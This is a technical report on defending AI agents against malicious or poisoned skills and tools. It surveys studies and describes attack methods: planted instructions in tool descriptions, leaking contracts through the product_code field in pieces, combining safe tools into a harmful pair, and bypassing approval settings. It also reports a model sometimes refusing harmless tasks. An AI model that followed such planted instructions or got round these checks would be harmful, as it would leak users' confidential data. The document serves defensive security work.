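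Reading a skill's document also misses any commands the agent improvises. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in 39 skills with the 144 commands that Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following them. Fifty of the 144, from 14 of the skills, were of a kind that did not appear in the skill's document. Improvising is not always harmful. One skill told the agent to download a script and run it immediately, and when that failed, the agent downloaded the script and read it instead.

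### Running the tool in a sandbox

A sandbox test records what a tool does when it runs. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes the largest such test of skills, which started with 98,380 skills from two public registries.

1. Patterns and a model review picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers put each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and login keys, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls.
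3. They ran it several times with different inputs and stopped it after 60 seconds.
4. If it sent the fake passwords anywhere, contacted an undisclosed address or did something similar, two researchers independently examined it. This applied to 762 skills.
5. They called a skill malicious only if both of them judged the harm intentional.

The registries removed all 157 skills that were confirmed to be malicious. On a balanced test set, 99.6% of the method's alarms were correct. Running a tool can show that it sent a password, whereas a scanner could only show that it contained code for reading one.

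However, the test can easily miss harm. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that had passed the first step. When they re-examined a sample of 413 suspicious skills not confirmed as malicious, they found that 93.2% contained triggers that the 60-second runs had not set off, such as a check for a certain date or a company's live server. Similarly, some ETUDE attacks did harm only outside the sandbox. A trigger isn't proof of malice, since legitimate software also behaves differently on a live server. But if every suspicious skill with such a trigger were malicious, the total would be about 4,000 instead of 157.

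TRUSS tests a skill by having an agent run it, which helps detect harm that depends on the agent's choices. Software between the agent and its tools checks each action before it takes effect. This can expose a skill that has the agent fetch a piece of text in one step and execute it several steps later, even when each step looks reasonable by itself. The test still covers only the tasks that someone thought to try.

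### Why surveys of public skills disagree

Surveys with these methods have produced very different figures.

| Study | Skills | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semia* | 13,728 | At least one critical risk, such as a high-impact action without an approval step | More than half |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Any of 14 patterns, from stealing passwords to loading a package without fixing its version | 26.1% |
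| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Intentional harm that two researchers confirmed after a sandbox run | 0.16% |

The last two studies have the same lead author and collected skills from the same two registries a month apart, in December 2025 and January 2026. The gap between 26.1% and 0.16% therefore comes mostly from different definitions of risk and standards of evidence. The 26.1% combines malicious, vulnerable and over-powerful skills because the scanner cannot reliably tell them apart. Only 5.2% of skills had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malice. Semia's figure is higher because it also includes skills that lack safeguards. For example, a skill that lets an agent trade currency without asking anyone counts as a critical risk, even if its code is correct.

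Almost every tool will fail a strict enough security standard. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that over 90% of popular skills failed its security requirements, and that the most popular ones were hardly better than the rest.

The share of malicious skills also depends on where and when someone counts, because a few attackers publish in bulk. One publisher was behind 54.1% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, with 85 near-identical imitations of well-known brands. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco put the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub at more than 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the registry. By May 31, 2026, Koc and colleagues found that ClawHub's automated review rated only 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%. Such campaigns also tend to repeat one trick. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and found that 607 instructed the user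 or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A scanner that does well on these skills may detect little besides that trick.

For the retailer, 0.16% is the better starting estimate of the chance that a random public skill was written to steal from it, though the true share may be several times higher. The figures above 25% are closer to how often a skill would need a fix or tighter permissions.

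### Three scanners on the same skills

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on all 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, flagged 7.8% of the skills. A pattern scanner flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector, which uses a model to judge a skill's instructions and powers, flagged 48.7%. Of the skills flagged at least once, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

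No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. This overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags so many skills. Even if it had flagged everything the pattern scanner did, the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. VirusTotal and the pattern scanner are a fairer comparison because they flag similar numbers of skills. They agreed on 586 of the 9,073 skills that either had flagged, or 6.5%.

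The scanners' results differ mainly because VirusTotal's antivirus programs look for known harmful files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry rated malicious, and SkillSpector only 6.8%. Among those rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. A retailer that relied on either scanner alone would miss many of these skills, and VirusTotal would miss about 90% of the skills that SkillSpector flags.

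None of this shows which scanner is right. The registry's ratings came almost entirely from another language model, GPT-5.5, which had seen all three scanners' results. Some agreement between a scanner and the rating is built in, so Koc and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as the truth. They plan a version in which people label some of the skills.

### How many alarms are false

Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, offer a test with known answers. They assembled 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful steps to popular skills. Before any agent used the skills, they ran several scanners on them, including these four:

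| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own model reviewer | 80 | 2 |
| The scanner from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, with model review | 50 | 4 |
| Cisco's pattern scanner | 26 | 5 |
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |

Most of the harmful steps were new, and the researchers had pointed them at harmless addresses. Antivirus programs therefore had little to recognise, which helps explain VirusTotal's zero detections.

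The best scanner caught 88% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Suppose a registry ran it on 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, the rate reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User*.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 141 | 19 | 160 |
| Not malicious | 3,994 | 95,846 | 99,840 |
| Total | 4,135 | 95,865 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

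(0.0016 × 0.88) / (0.0016 × 0.88 + 0.9984 × 0.04) ≈ 3.4%

so about 97% of the alarms are false. Malicious skills are so rare that a small error rate among all the others swamps them. With the second scanner in the table, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

Two false alarms in 50 is a small sample, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Even at 1%, 88% of the alarms would be false. The share of skills that are malicious matters more. If it were 4%, as it would be if every dormant trigger in the sandbox study hid an attack, about half of the alarms would be correct. The reviewer's 88% detection rate may also be too high for real skills, since the researchers designed both the reviewer and most of the attacks.

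How much work false alarms create depends on who receives them. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At 20 minutes each, the registry would need almost 1,400 hours to review its 4,135 alarms. The retailer could refuse any flagged tool and look for another, and would lose only about one tool in 25. A clean result is also useful to the retailer, because it lowers the chance that a tool is malicious from 0.16% to 0.02%. But these figures describe a random skill from a registry. If a compromised freight agent is pushing one particular skill, the prevalence of malicious skills in the registry is a poor guide to whether that skill is safe.

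### Whether agents notice harm while they work

An agent using a tool could serve as a last check by noticing that a skill is leading it to do something wrong. AgentTrap's main experiment tested this. Each agent received an ordinary request, such as editing a document or preparing a report, with a skill for the job already installed. AgentTrap recorded everything the agent did and compared that with signs of success defined in advance. It counted an attack as blocked only if the agent reached the harmful part and then refused, stopped or contained it.

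They tested eight models with a minimal set of tools, and most of them also inside a full agent framework. A selection of the results, out of 91 malicious tasks:

| Model | Set-up | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal | 73 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 |
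| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |

In the remaining tasks, the agent either didn't trigger the attack, left no evidence of it, or produced an unclear result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often noticed the harm. No other model blocked more than 10 attacks in any set-up. Sonnet's caution also led it to refuse a few harmless tasks, 5 out of 50 with minimal tools.

Zhuang and colleagues credit Claude Code with more active defence because Sonnet blocked 56 attacks there, compared with 30 when it had minimal tools. But successful attacks also nearly doubled. Of the attacks that were either blocked or successful, 37% succeeded in Claude Code and 36% with minimal tools. The framework seems to have led Sonnet to encounter more of the attacks without making it better at recognising them.

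Agents did best against suspicious hidden text and open attempts to override their instructions. They did worst when the harmful step looked like routine set-up, such as changing a configuration file or connecting to a new server. They often still finished the user's task correctly, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. All eight models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers spread the attacks evenly over 16 types of harm, so the success rates do not measure how often users encounter these harms.

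### Two harmless tools that are harmful together

Suppose the purchasing agent has a tool that reads supplier contracts and cannot connect to the internet. The retailer has tested it, and it is safe. The tariff tool can send text to a server but cannot open files, and it is safe too. Once the agent has both, a planted instruction can make it read a contract with the first tool and paste the text into the `product_code` field of the second. The contract then leaves the company, even though testing each tool separately would find no fault.

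Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often skills could combine in this way. They listed each skill's capabilities, such as reading files (R) or sending data over the network (N), and defined ten forbidden combinations. The contract tool has the set {R} and the tariff tool has {N}. Neither set contains the forbidden combination {R, N}, but their union does.

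Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. These form 211,575 pairs, and the software flagged 22.25% of them. It found capabilities by searching for patterns, so many of the flags were wrong. In a sample of 200 flagged combinations, which two models labeled and a person then checked, about 18% were real risks after weighting. The researchers estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs, or more than 8,000, are risky and that a skill-by-skill scan cannot detect them.

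A risky pair of skills does harm only if the agent combines them in the risky way. In one test, researchers directly asked models with a suitable pair installed to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded the program in all 39 trials and ran it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when they had no skills installed, doing so in 17 of 18 trials. An agent that can already run commands and use the internet gains little power from such a pair. The danger is greater for an agent like the retailer's if its operator has limited its abilities and relies on those limits.

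To catch dangerous pairs, the retailer would have to test each new tool with every tool the agent already has. If the agent has 20 tools, adding the tariff tool creates 20 new pairs to test, and a harmful combination may require three or more tools.

### Why no test can decide every case

Better scanners will make fewer mistakes, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect one. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

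The argument works by contradiction. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a tool ever sends out the retailer's contracts. Take any program P and build this tool around it:

```
run P and ignore its output
send the contracts to an outside address
```

Assume that P itself sends nothing. The tool leaks the contracts if P finishes, but never reaches the second line if P runs forever. The perfect test would therefore reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect test cannot exist.

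The theorem applies only to a test that must be right about every possible program, so it doesn't rule out a test that may answer "I can't tell." A reviewer can often be certain about a simple forty-line script, and the retailer can reject whatever it cannot understand. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has, but checking every state of a real machine would take far too long to be practical.

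The retailer can ask the publisher for a proof that a tool is safe. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the sender does the harder work of finding the proof, and the receiver only has to check it.

1. The retailer publishes a safety rule.
2. The publisher writes the tool and a formal proof that it obeys the rule, and sends both.
3. The retailer's software works out from the code itself which logical statement has to be true for the rule to hold.
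4. A small program checks that the proof establishes this statement. If it does, the tool may run.

Suppose the tool stores 100 duty rates, numbered 0 to 99, and the rule forbids reading any memory outside that list. The tool contains these lines:

```
if i < 0 or i > 99: return "unknown"
return rates[i]
```

The second line runs only if the first has not returned an answer. The proof must therefore show that every whole number i that is neither below 0 nor above 99 lies between 0 and 99, which is obvious. If an attacker changes the 99 in the code to 100, the proof must also cover i = 100, which is outside that range, so no valid proof exists. The retailer doesn't need to know who sent the tool or whether anyone altered it on the way, because any version that passes obeys the rule.

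The proof covers only the rule, so the duty rates could all still be wrong. A rule such as "reveals nothing confidential" is also much harder to state and prove than one about memory. It is harder still to prove anything about written instructions in a skill, because their effect depends on how a model interprets them.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by requiring a proof for each tool call instead of for the tool's code. The contract is a condition that must always be true. Suppose the retailer's customs account must never fall below £1,000. The agent last saw a balance of £5,000, and another agent may withdraw up to £2,000 before the next payment goes through. A duty payment of £1,500 would leave at least £1,500, so the agent can prove the payment is safe. A payment of £2,500 might leave only £500, so no proof exists and the call does not run. The proof has to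 cover everything the agent cannot see and every change the rules allow before the call runs.

However, these proofs rely on a description of what each tool can do. If the payment tool charged a fee that the description left out, the balance could still fall too low despite a correct proof. The retailer would have to write its own description of a stranger's tool or find another reason to trust it.

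The retailer can also limit what a tool can do instead of trying to predict its behavior. If the tool built around P runs in a sandbox with no outside connection, it can't send the contracts out, whether or not P ever finishes. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, because this approach doesn't require deciding anything about the program.

Confinement can't correct a wrong duty rate, and it must still allow what the tool needs to do its job. The tariff tool needs a connection to its server, and anything the agent writes in the `product_code` field can be sent out over that connection. The retailer can limit what gets out by allowing only a six-digit customs code in the field, which is enough for a lookup but far too short to hold the text of a contract.

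## Permission policies for received tools

Before the purchasing agent uses the tariff tool, the retailer can write down what the tool may do and have software check every call against those rules. Suppose the agent has installed the tool as a package on the retailer's own machine. The policy should specify which version it covers, who supplied that version, which task it is for, what data may go in, what effects the tool may have, and when the permission ends. It might look like this:

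```yaml
tool: lookup_tariff
version: 1.4.0, SHA-256 9f2c...
publisher: tariff-publisher
offered_by: the shipping firm's freight agent
task: purchase order 8841
inputs:
  product_code: six digits
  origin: two-letter country code
  destination: GB
  manufacturer: ask a person
effects:
  network: the publisher's tariff server only
  files: none
  other programs: none
limit: 20 calls
expires: 18:00 today
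everything else: deny
```

The hash prevents an update from inheriting the permission, and the task prevents the agent from continuing to use the tool for orders that nobody had in mind when they approved it. The fourth input is for duties that vary by manufacturer. Including it assumes that version 1.4.0 accepts a manufacturer's name as an option.

The purchasing agent now proposes three calls, all for mugs from Vietnam to the United Kingdom:

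| Inputs | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 691200, VN, GB | Allowed | Every input fits, and the task, time and number of calls are within the limits |
| "691200, contract price £1.85 a mug", VN, GB | Denied | The product code is not six digits |
| 691200, VN, GB, and the mug factory's name | Sent to a person | The call names a manufacturer |

The model may have written the second call because it followed a poisoned description or because it made a mistake. The decision is the same in both cases because it depends only on the input. The person who receives the third call can look up whether the duty on mugs varies by manufacturer. If it doesn't, the agent can repeat the lookup without the manufacturer's name.

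### Least privilege and checking every access

Least privilege, one of the ideas behind a permission policy for received tools, comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). It means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong.

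Complete mediation means checking authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. The retailer's software should therefore compare the tool's hash with the policy before each call, not only at installation.

The last line of the policy follows a third principle, fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses anything not explicitly permitted. This makes omissions easier to notice. If the retailer forgets to list the tariff server, every lookup fails and someone complains within the hour. With a list of forbidden addresses instead, the tool could send data to an address missing from the list for months without anyone noticing.

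Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, least privilege, is especially hard to apply to a tool that an agent has just received, because the recipient may not know what access the tool needs until a call fails.

### Where software can enforce the policy

The retailer can put its rules in four places, and none of them gives a full view of what happens.

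| Place | What is visible there | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The whole conversation, including the purpose of the task | What the tool's code does |
| The host program | Each call the model proposes, its inputs and the user's request | What the tool's code does once it starts |
| A gateway between agents and tool servers | Calls and results from every agent that connects through it | Tools that run on the agent's own machine, and usually the reason for a call |
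| The operating system | The files a program opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes | The task, and the meaning of the text that passes through |

Written instructions are the weakest of these, because the model also reads the attacker's text and may follow that instead. Microsoft tested an agent protected only by written safety rules with 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks, and more than one in four of the attacks succeeded. The test is small, and Microsoft published it in April 2026 to introduce its own gateway, the Agent Governance Toolkit. Instructions are still worth writing, because a fixed rule cannot judge whether a lookup makes sense for the order.

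An operator can often check tool calls in the host program using hooks, which are points where the host pauses to run other software. Docker's *Hooks* describes commands that run at set moments in an agent's work and can block a tool call or approve it without asking anyone. Microsoft's toolkit applies similar checks at a gateway. It scans tool definitions before the agent receives them, checks each call against the operator's rules, and inspects the results on the way back. The rule check typically adds less than a millisecond.

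The tariff policy has to be enforced in at least two of these places. If the tool's script opens a file of saved passwords during a lookup, the host program records only a call with a valid six-digit code. The operating system can block the script from opening the file. But it would allow the connection to the tariff server even if the request contained the contract price, so the host has to check the inputs.

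### TrustProbe: from a skill's text to a sensitive operation

Many agents already have some of these checks, but a check helps only if harmful calls pass through it. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 open-source agents with a system called TrustProbe.

1. TrustProbe analyses an agent's source code for routes that lead from a skill's contents to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file. It found 1,566 routes.
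2. For each route, a language model writes a plausible skill with a unique marker in one of its fields.
3. A fresh agent session uses the skill. TrustProbe records whether the marker turns up in the inputs of the sensitive operation, and whether the program took the expected route.
4. If not, the model revises the skill and tries again, within a fixed budget.
5. For each confirmed route, the researchers check separately that harm occurred, for example that the agent disclosed a planted file.

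They verified 104 weaknesses, ranging from 24 in OpenClaw to one each in DB-GPT and Agent Zero. Forty-nine let the skill's author choose a command for the agent to run, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests and one ran code. In one OpenClaw case, the user only asked the agent to use the skill and follow its instructions. The agent took a command from one of the skill's input fields and ran it unaltered.

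Skills exist to direct agents, so running a command from one can be normal behaviour. The researchers count it as a failure only if nobody validated the text for that operation, the user had not consented to that kind of use, and the software had lost track of where the text came from. That standard seems fair, although it means that some of the 104 weaknesses follow from deliberate design choices. All the agents ran on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with permissive settings and, in all but one case, no sandbox.

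When Wang and colleagues then removed the skills and pasted the same text into an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 weaknesses were still exploitable. OpenClaw's own instructions tell the model to look through the installed skills before it replies, then read and follow any that match the task. Those instructions don't cover pasted messages, and only one of OpenClaw's 24 weaknesses was still exploitable. In the coding agent Pochi, where ordinary messages can easily reach the same operations, 9 of 13 were still exploitable.

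The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of installation. The 104 attempts were the ones that had already succeeded with an installed skill, and agents' behavior varies between runs, so some would probably have failed in a second run even with the skills installed. Still, a drop of two-thirds suggests that a retailer cannot judge a skill by pasting it into a chat and seeing what happens.

The researchers also installed 633 real skills from public collections. In 743 of 2,963 tests (25.1%), something from the skill reached one of the weak routes. An honest skill may supply a web address or a file name, so this result doesn't make the skills malicious, but an attacker could often start from an existing skill and change very little. The researchers turned 15 of these skills into working attacks with small edits, such as changing the web domain. In one of these attacks, the agent sent a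 full set of login credentials to the attacker's address.

### Why strict approval settings still let attacks through

Eight of the 11 agents let users require approval for certain actions. These eight accounted for 89 of the weaknesses. Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on them under the strictest settings that worked without a person present. The settings visibly blocked 40 attacks, another 18 failed for unclear reasons, and 31 still succeeded.

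In nine of the 31 cases, the user's rule covered the action but the agent never checked it. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules that forbade certain tools but failed to load those rules at startup. OpenClaw checked its approval settings on two routes for running commands but not on the default local one. Both are failures of complete mediation, and a user who looked only at the settings page would have seen no sign of either.

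In the other 22 cases, the rule worked but did not cover the operation. Nineteen of these occurred because OpenClaw could require approval for commands but not for its file tools. In Hermes Agent, the user could block the terminal, but a file-search tool started its own command shell. An operating-system rule against starting other programs would have applied to both tools.

Of the 31 attacks that survived, 22 were in OpenClaw. Only 9 of 65 survived in the other seven agents, and none survived in OpenCode, Cline or Mistral Vibe. Approval settings can therefore work well, but the retailer should test its own. It could have the agent attempt a harmless action that the policy forbids, then check the log for the refusal.

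### SkillGuard's permission lists

Most of those settings apply to the agent as a whole. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each skill its own list of permissions, much as Android does for phone apps. The list, called a manifest, names capabilities such as reading files or posting data to the web. Each entry is set to allow, confirm or deny, and can be limited, for example to files in the current project.

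Before the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard translates the call into a capability and looks it up in the session's permissions. If the entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the call once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the original limits, so letting a skill read project files does not give it access to the rest of the disk.

Commands are harder to classify, because a single one can read files, install software and contact a server. In SkillGuard, a small agent with read-only access examines the command and any scripts it runs, then lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard blocks the command if this analysis fails. The drawback is that the protection again depends partly on a language model's judgement.

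Pan and colleagues tested the system on 50 skills with three coding agents. In one version of each skill, the malicious instruction was disguised as a routine step, and in another it was obvious.

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised attacks that succeeded | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, with a disguised attack present | 87.1% | 80.6% |

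Codex CLI accounted for the entire drop in completed tasks, falling from 40 of 41 to 32, while Gemini CLI and Claude Code stayed level. On average, the agents also used 24.7% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

Many of the surviving attacks needed only permissions that the skill already had. One email skill could legitimately send messages, and the malicious instruction told the agent to forward the entire inbox to an outside address. A policy that limited recipients, as the tariff policy limits the tool to a single server, would have stopped that. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document. Editing the document was the skill's job, so file permissions could not block the attack without also blocking the task.

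The test may understate how much protection manifests give, because the test software approved every request that a manifest declared, and a careful person might have refused some. But it may also overstate the protection, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, from the harmless versions of the skills. A dishonest publisher would declare whatever the attack needed, so the retailer should write the permission list for a stranger's tool itself, or at least cut down the publisher's list.

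### Tracking where data came from

Software could distinguish the inbox attack from legitimate use if it recorded who chose the recipient. None of the 11 agents in the TrustProbe study records whether a tool input came from the user or from a skill. Three of them do use a skill's origin, but to relax the checks. OpenClaw, for instance, has a setting to automatically trust programs bundled with an installed skill.

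Attaching such information to data is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "putting strings on information" and describe ADEPT, a system that tracked the secrecy level of everything a program read. Any file the program then wrote received the highest of those levels. By the same rule, if the purchasing agent combines a public duty rate with a confidential contract price, the result is confidential.

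A language model makes this rule hard to use, because everything it reads enters one context. After the agent has opened a single confidential contract, all its later output would have to count as confidential, including a note about lunch. Debenedetti and colleagues, in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, avoid this with a system called CaMeL, which splits the work between two models:

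1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. The second model has no tools. It extracts facts from untrusted text, such as the duty rate from a tool's result.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. With every value, it keeps a record of the sources behind it and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the operator's policy.

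Suppose the buyer asks the agent to add the duty on the mugs to the freight quote and send the total to the buyer's own address. The tariff tool returns the rate along with an instruction to email the factory's contract to a stranger. The first model never reads the instruction, and its program contains no step that sends a contract. If the tool instead supplied a false email address, the record would show that the address came from the tool, and a policy could block the message.

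On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, a modest drop from 84% for an undefended system. However, the guarantees cover only what the policy forbids, so the program would still accept a false duty rate. The design is also better suited to tasks that the first model can plan in advance than to open-ended work, where the agent has to read a document to find out what to do next.

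### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Hooks differ between agent platforms, so a retailer that changes platforms may have to rebuild its checks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), part of a community best known for its lists of common software security risks, announced the Agent Control Standard in September to address this. According to the project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines how platforms expose hooks and how portable policies use them.

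Pillar Security, which contributed to the Agent Control Standard, describes how it works in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. Before an action runs, the host sends details such as the tool, its inputs and earlier turns to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. A draft of version 0.1.0 of the standard has 16 hooks and lets the Guardian give one of five answers: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. With "modify", the Guardian could remove the factory's name from a tariff lookup and let the rest go ahead.

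Two optional parts of the draft matter most for received tools. One requires the host to report every tool an agent adds during a session and lets the Guardian refuse it. The other attaches a record of origin to data. A platform can conform to the standard without either, so the retailer would have to ask which parts a platform supports. The Guardian also depends on the host to call it, so it never receives an action whose route skips the hook, as OpenClaw's local commands skipped the approval check.

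### What human approval catches

A person can use knowledge that isn't in the policy. The buyer may know that the mug factory changed its name last month, or that nobody at the retailer ordered 40,000 mugs. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. Such a rule leaves room for a person to judge whether the access is needed.

A person approving a tool call can judge it only by the information on the screen. In the ETUDE experiments, for instance, someone approving calls to the updated tools would have seen nothing suspicious. Requests in technical form are also easy to misread. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that people make errors when they have to translate their aims into a very different language. "Send the mug factory's name to the tariff publisher?" is easier to judge than the same request in a block of JSON.

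Frequent requests also wear people down. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee approves 200 calls each working day and one in 2,000 is harmful. The employee would see a harmful call about once every two weeks, after clicking "allow" about 2,000 times.

The best-known measurements come from phones. In *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen while installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The screen appeared once per app, so the study shows inattention more than fatigue, and a business user approving a payment may take more care. There is less evidence for agents. Wang and colleagues report that users typically turn on automatic approval for long tasks, because stopping at every call defeats the purpose of leaving an agent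 to work alone, but they give no figures. In the SkillGuard and ETUDE tests, software approved the requests, so the results cannot show how many bad calls a person would catch.

The retailer can have a person review only the calls where review is likely to matter. The tariff policy allows ordinary lookups, refuses malformed ones and sends only those involving the manufacturer to a person. A person can also approve a whole task with limits, such as 20 lookups for one order, instead of approving each call. For actions that are hard to undo, the agent can prepare a draft order for someone to send. Large payments might need approval from two people, following another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one.

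A second model could review the requests without fatigue, but the same misleading text might also lead it to the wrong decision. If nobody answers a request, the call should stay blocked while the agent continues with other work.

### Harm that builds up over permitted calls

As with authorisation drift, every call in a series can pass its check while the series as a whole does harm, even if all the calls use a single tool.

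A six-digit product code cannot hold a contract, but a compromised agent can send the contract in pieces. There are a million possible codes, so each call can carry

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits.

A contract of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 16,000 bits and would take about 800 calls to leak, all of which would satisfy the rule on product codes. The limit of 20 calls reduces the leak to about 50 characters, which is too little for a contract but enough for a price or a password. Accepting only codes that exist in the customs tariff would reduce it further.

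A tool can also use permitted answers to work out information it isn't allowed to read. Saltzer and Schroeder note that when a system releases statistics about a group but no individual records, it is difficult to prevent users from deducing those records. Suppose an analysis tool may read the retailer's total spending only for groups of five or more suppliers. If it learns that the total is £600,000 for six suppliers and £520,000 for five of them, it can deduce that the sixth received £80,000.

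*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives cases where separate limits fail together. In one, a policy allows a single helper agent at a time, but an attacker gets around it by registering four identities and enrolling one free helper with each. In another, an agent buys a service and gets a refund. The money returns to the budget, but the credential that came with the service still works.

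Their remedy is to check each new resource against everything the agent already holds, and to count all identities under the same control as one. In their tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers specified these cases in advance, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't measure how many real attacks they would catch.

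Current products do less. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet detect when a series of permitted calls is harmful in combination. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which is separate from OWASP's similarly named design, keeps no memory between calls that could affect a later decision, so the host program has to supply any history that a rule needs.

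For the tariff tool, the retailer could count lookups per day as well as per task, and flag a sudden rise in the number of different product codes. Tighter limits will sometimes stop a large but legitimate order, and a patient attacker can stay below them by spreading calls over several weeks or agents. If the tool's calls pass through a gateway, the gateway is the best place to keep the totals, because each host program records only its own agent's calls.

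## Withdrawing a tool and finding who is responsible

A tool may turn out to be harmful even after the retailer has accepted it under a strict policy. Suppose that at 14:10, while the purchasing agent is still looking up duties, the publisher discovers that version 1.4.0 of the tariff tool copies passwords from the machine it runs on. The retailer's policy denies the tool access to the retailer's files. But the purchasing agent has already passed the package to a customs broker's agent. The broker set no such limits, and the publisher has never heard of the broker.

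### Four ways to withdraw a tool

"Withdrawing" the tool can mean any of four actions, and no single party can take them all.

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the registry entry | The publisher or the registry's operator | Other agents finding the tool there | Installed copies, and files that agents pass on directly |
| Revoke the signature | The publisher or the certificate's issuer | New installations, if the software checks for revocation | Copies whose signature the software checked only once |
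| Cancel the access tokens | The service that issued them | The tool's calls to that service | Anything the tool does without that service |
| Delete installed copies | The operator of each machine | The tool's own code on that machine | Other programs it installed, and the use of data it has already sent |

Removing the registry entry is the easiest action but has the least effect here, because the purchasing agent does not consult the registry before each lookup and keeps running its copy. The file still matches the hash in the retailer's policy, its signature is still valid, and the customs data service still accepts its token. The broker's agent can also pass the package to a fourth company that never visits the registry.

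Revoking the signature is awkward if the publisher used Sigstore, because no signing key or current certificate is left to revoke. The publisher would instead have to announce the bad file's hash, and each recipient's software would have to check for such announcements.

Work started with a token can continue after the token is cancelled. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an agent may already have used the token to obtain further credentials or to start a job at another company. If the tariff tool had scheduled an overnight export of shipment records, the export might still run. MCP and A2A both treat cancelling a task as a request, so a reply that accepts the cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In a small simulated test, a previously scheduled action still went ahead in all three runs that relied on cancelling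 the task or withdrawing the authority at its source. A block at the point where the action would take effect stopped it in both runs that included one.

The purchasing agent may also have saved a note that `lookup_tariff` is the approved way to find duties. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined this problem in agents that share a memory, where one revoked fact can lead several agents to act unsafely. Filtering revoked facts out of the memory reduced unsafe actions to 0 in 810 trials.

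A withdrawal can also remove too much access. If the shipping firm cancels the access it lent to the purchasing agent, the retailer should not lose access it obtained directly from the customs service. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes that a revocation specify one link between two parties, so an agent keeps any access it holds by another route.

### How long a withdrawal takes

Three common methods differ mainly in how long a withdrawn tool can keep working.

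| Method | How it works | Longest delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Software regularly downloads a list of withdrawn tools or credentials | The time between downloads, or no limit if the software stays offline and trusts its old list | Few |
| Short-lived credential | The token expires unless the issuer renews it | The lifetime of the token | Frequent renewals |
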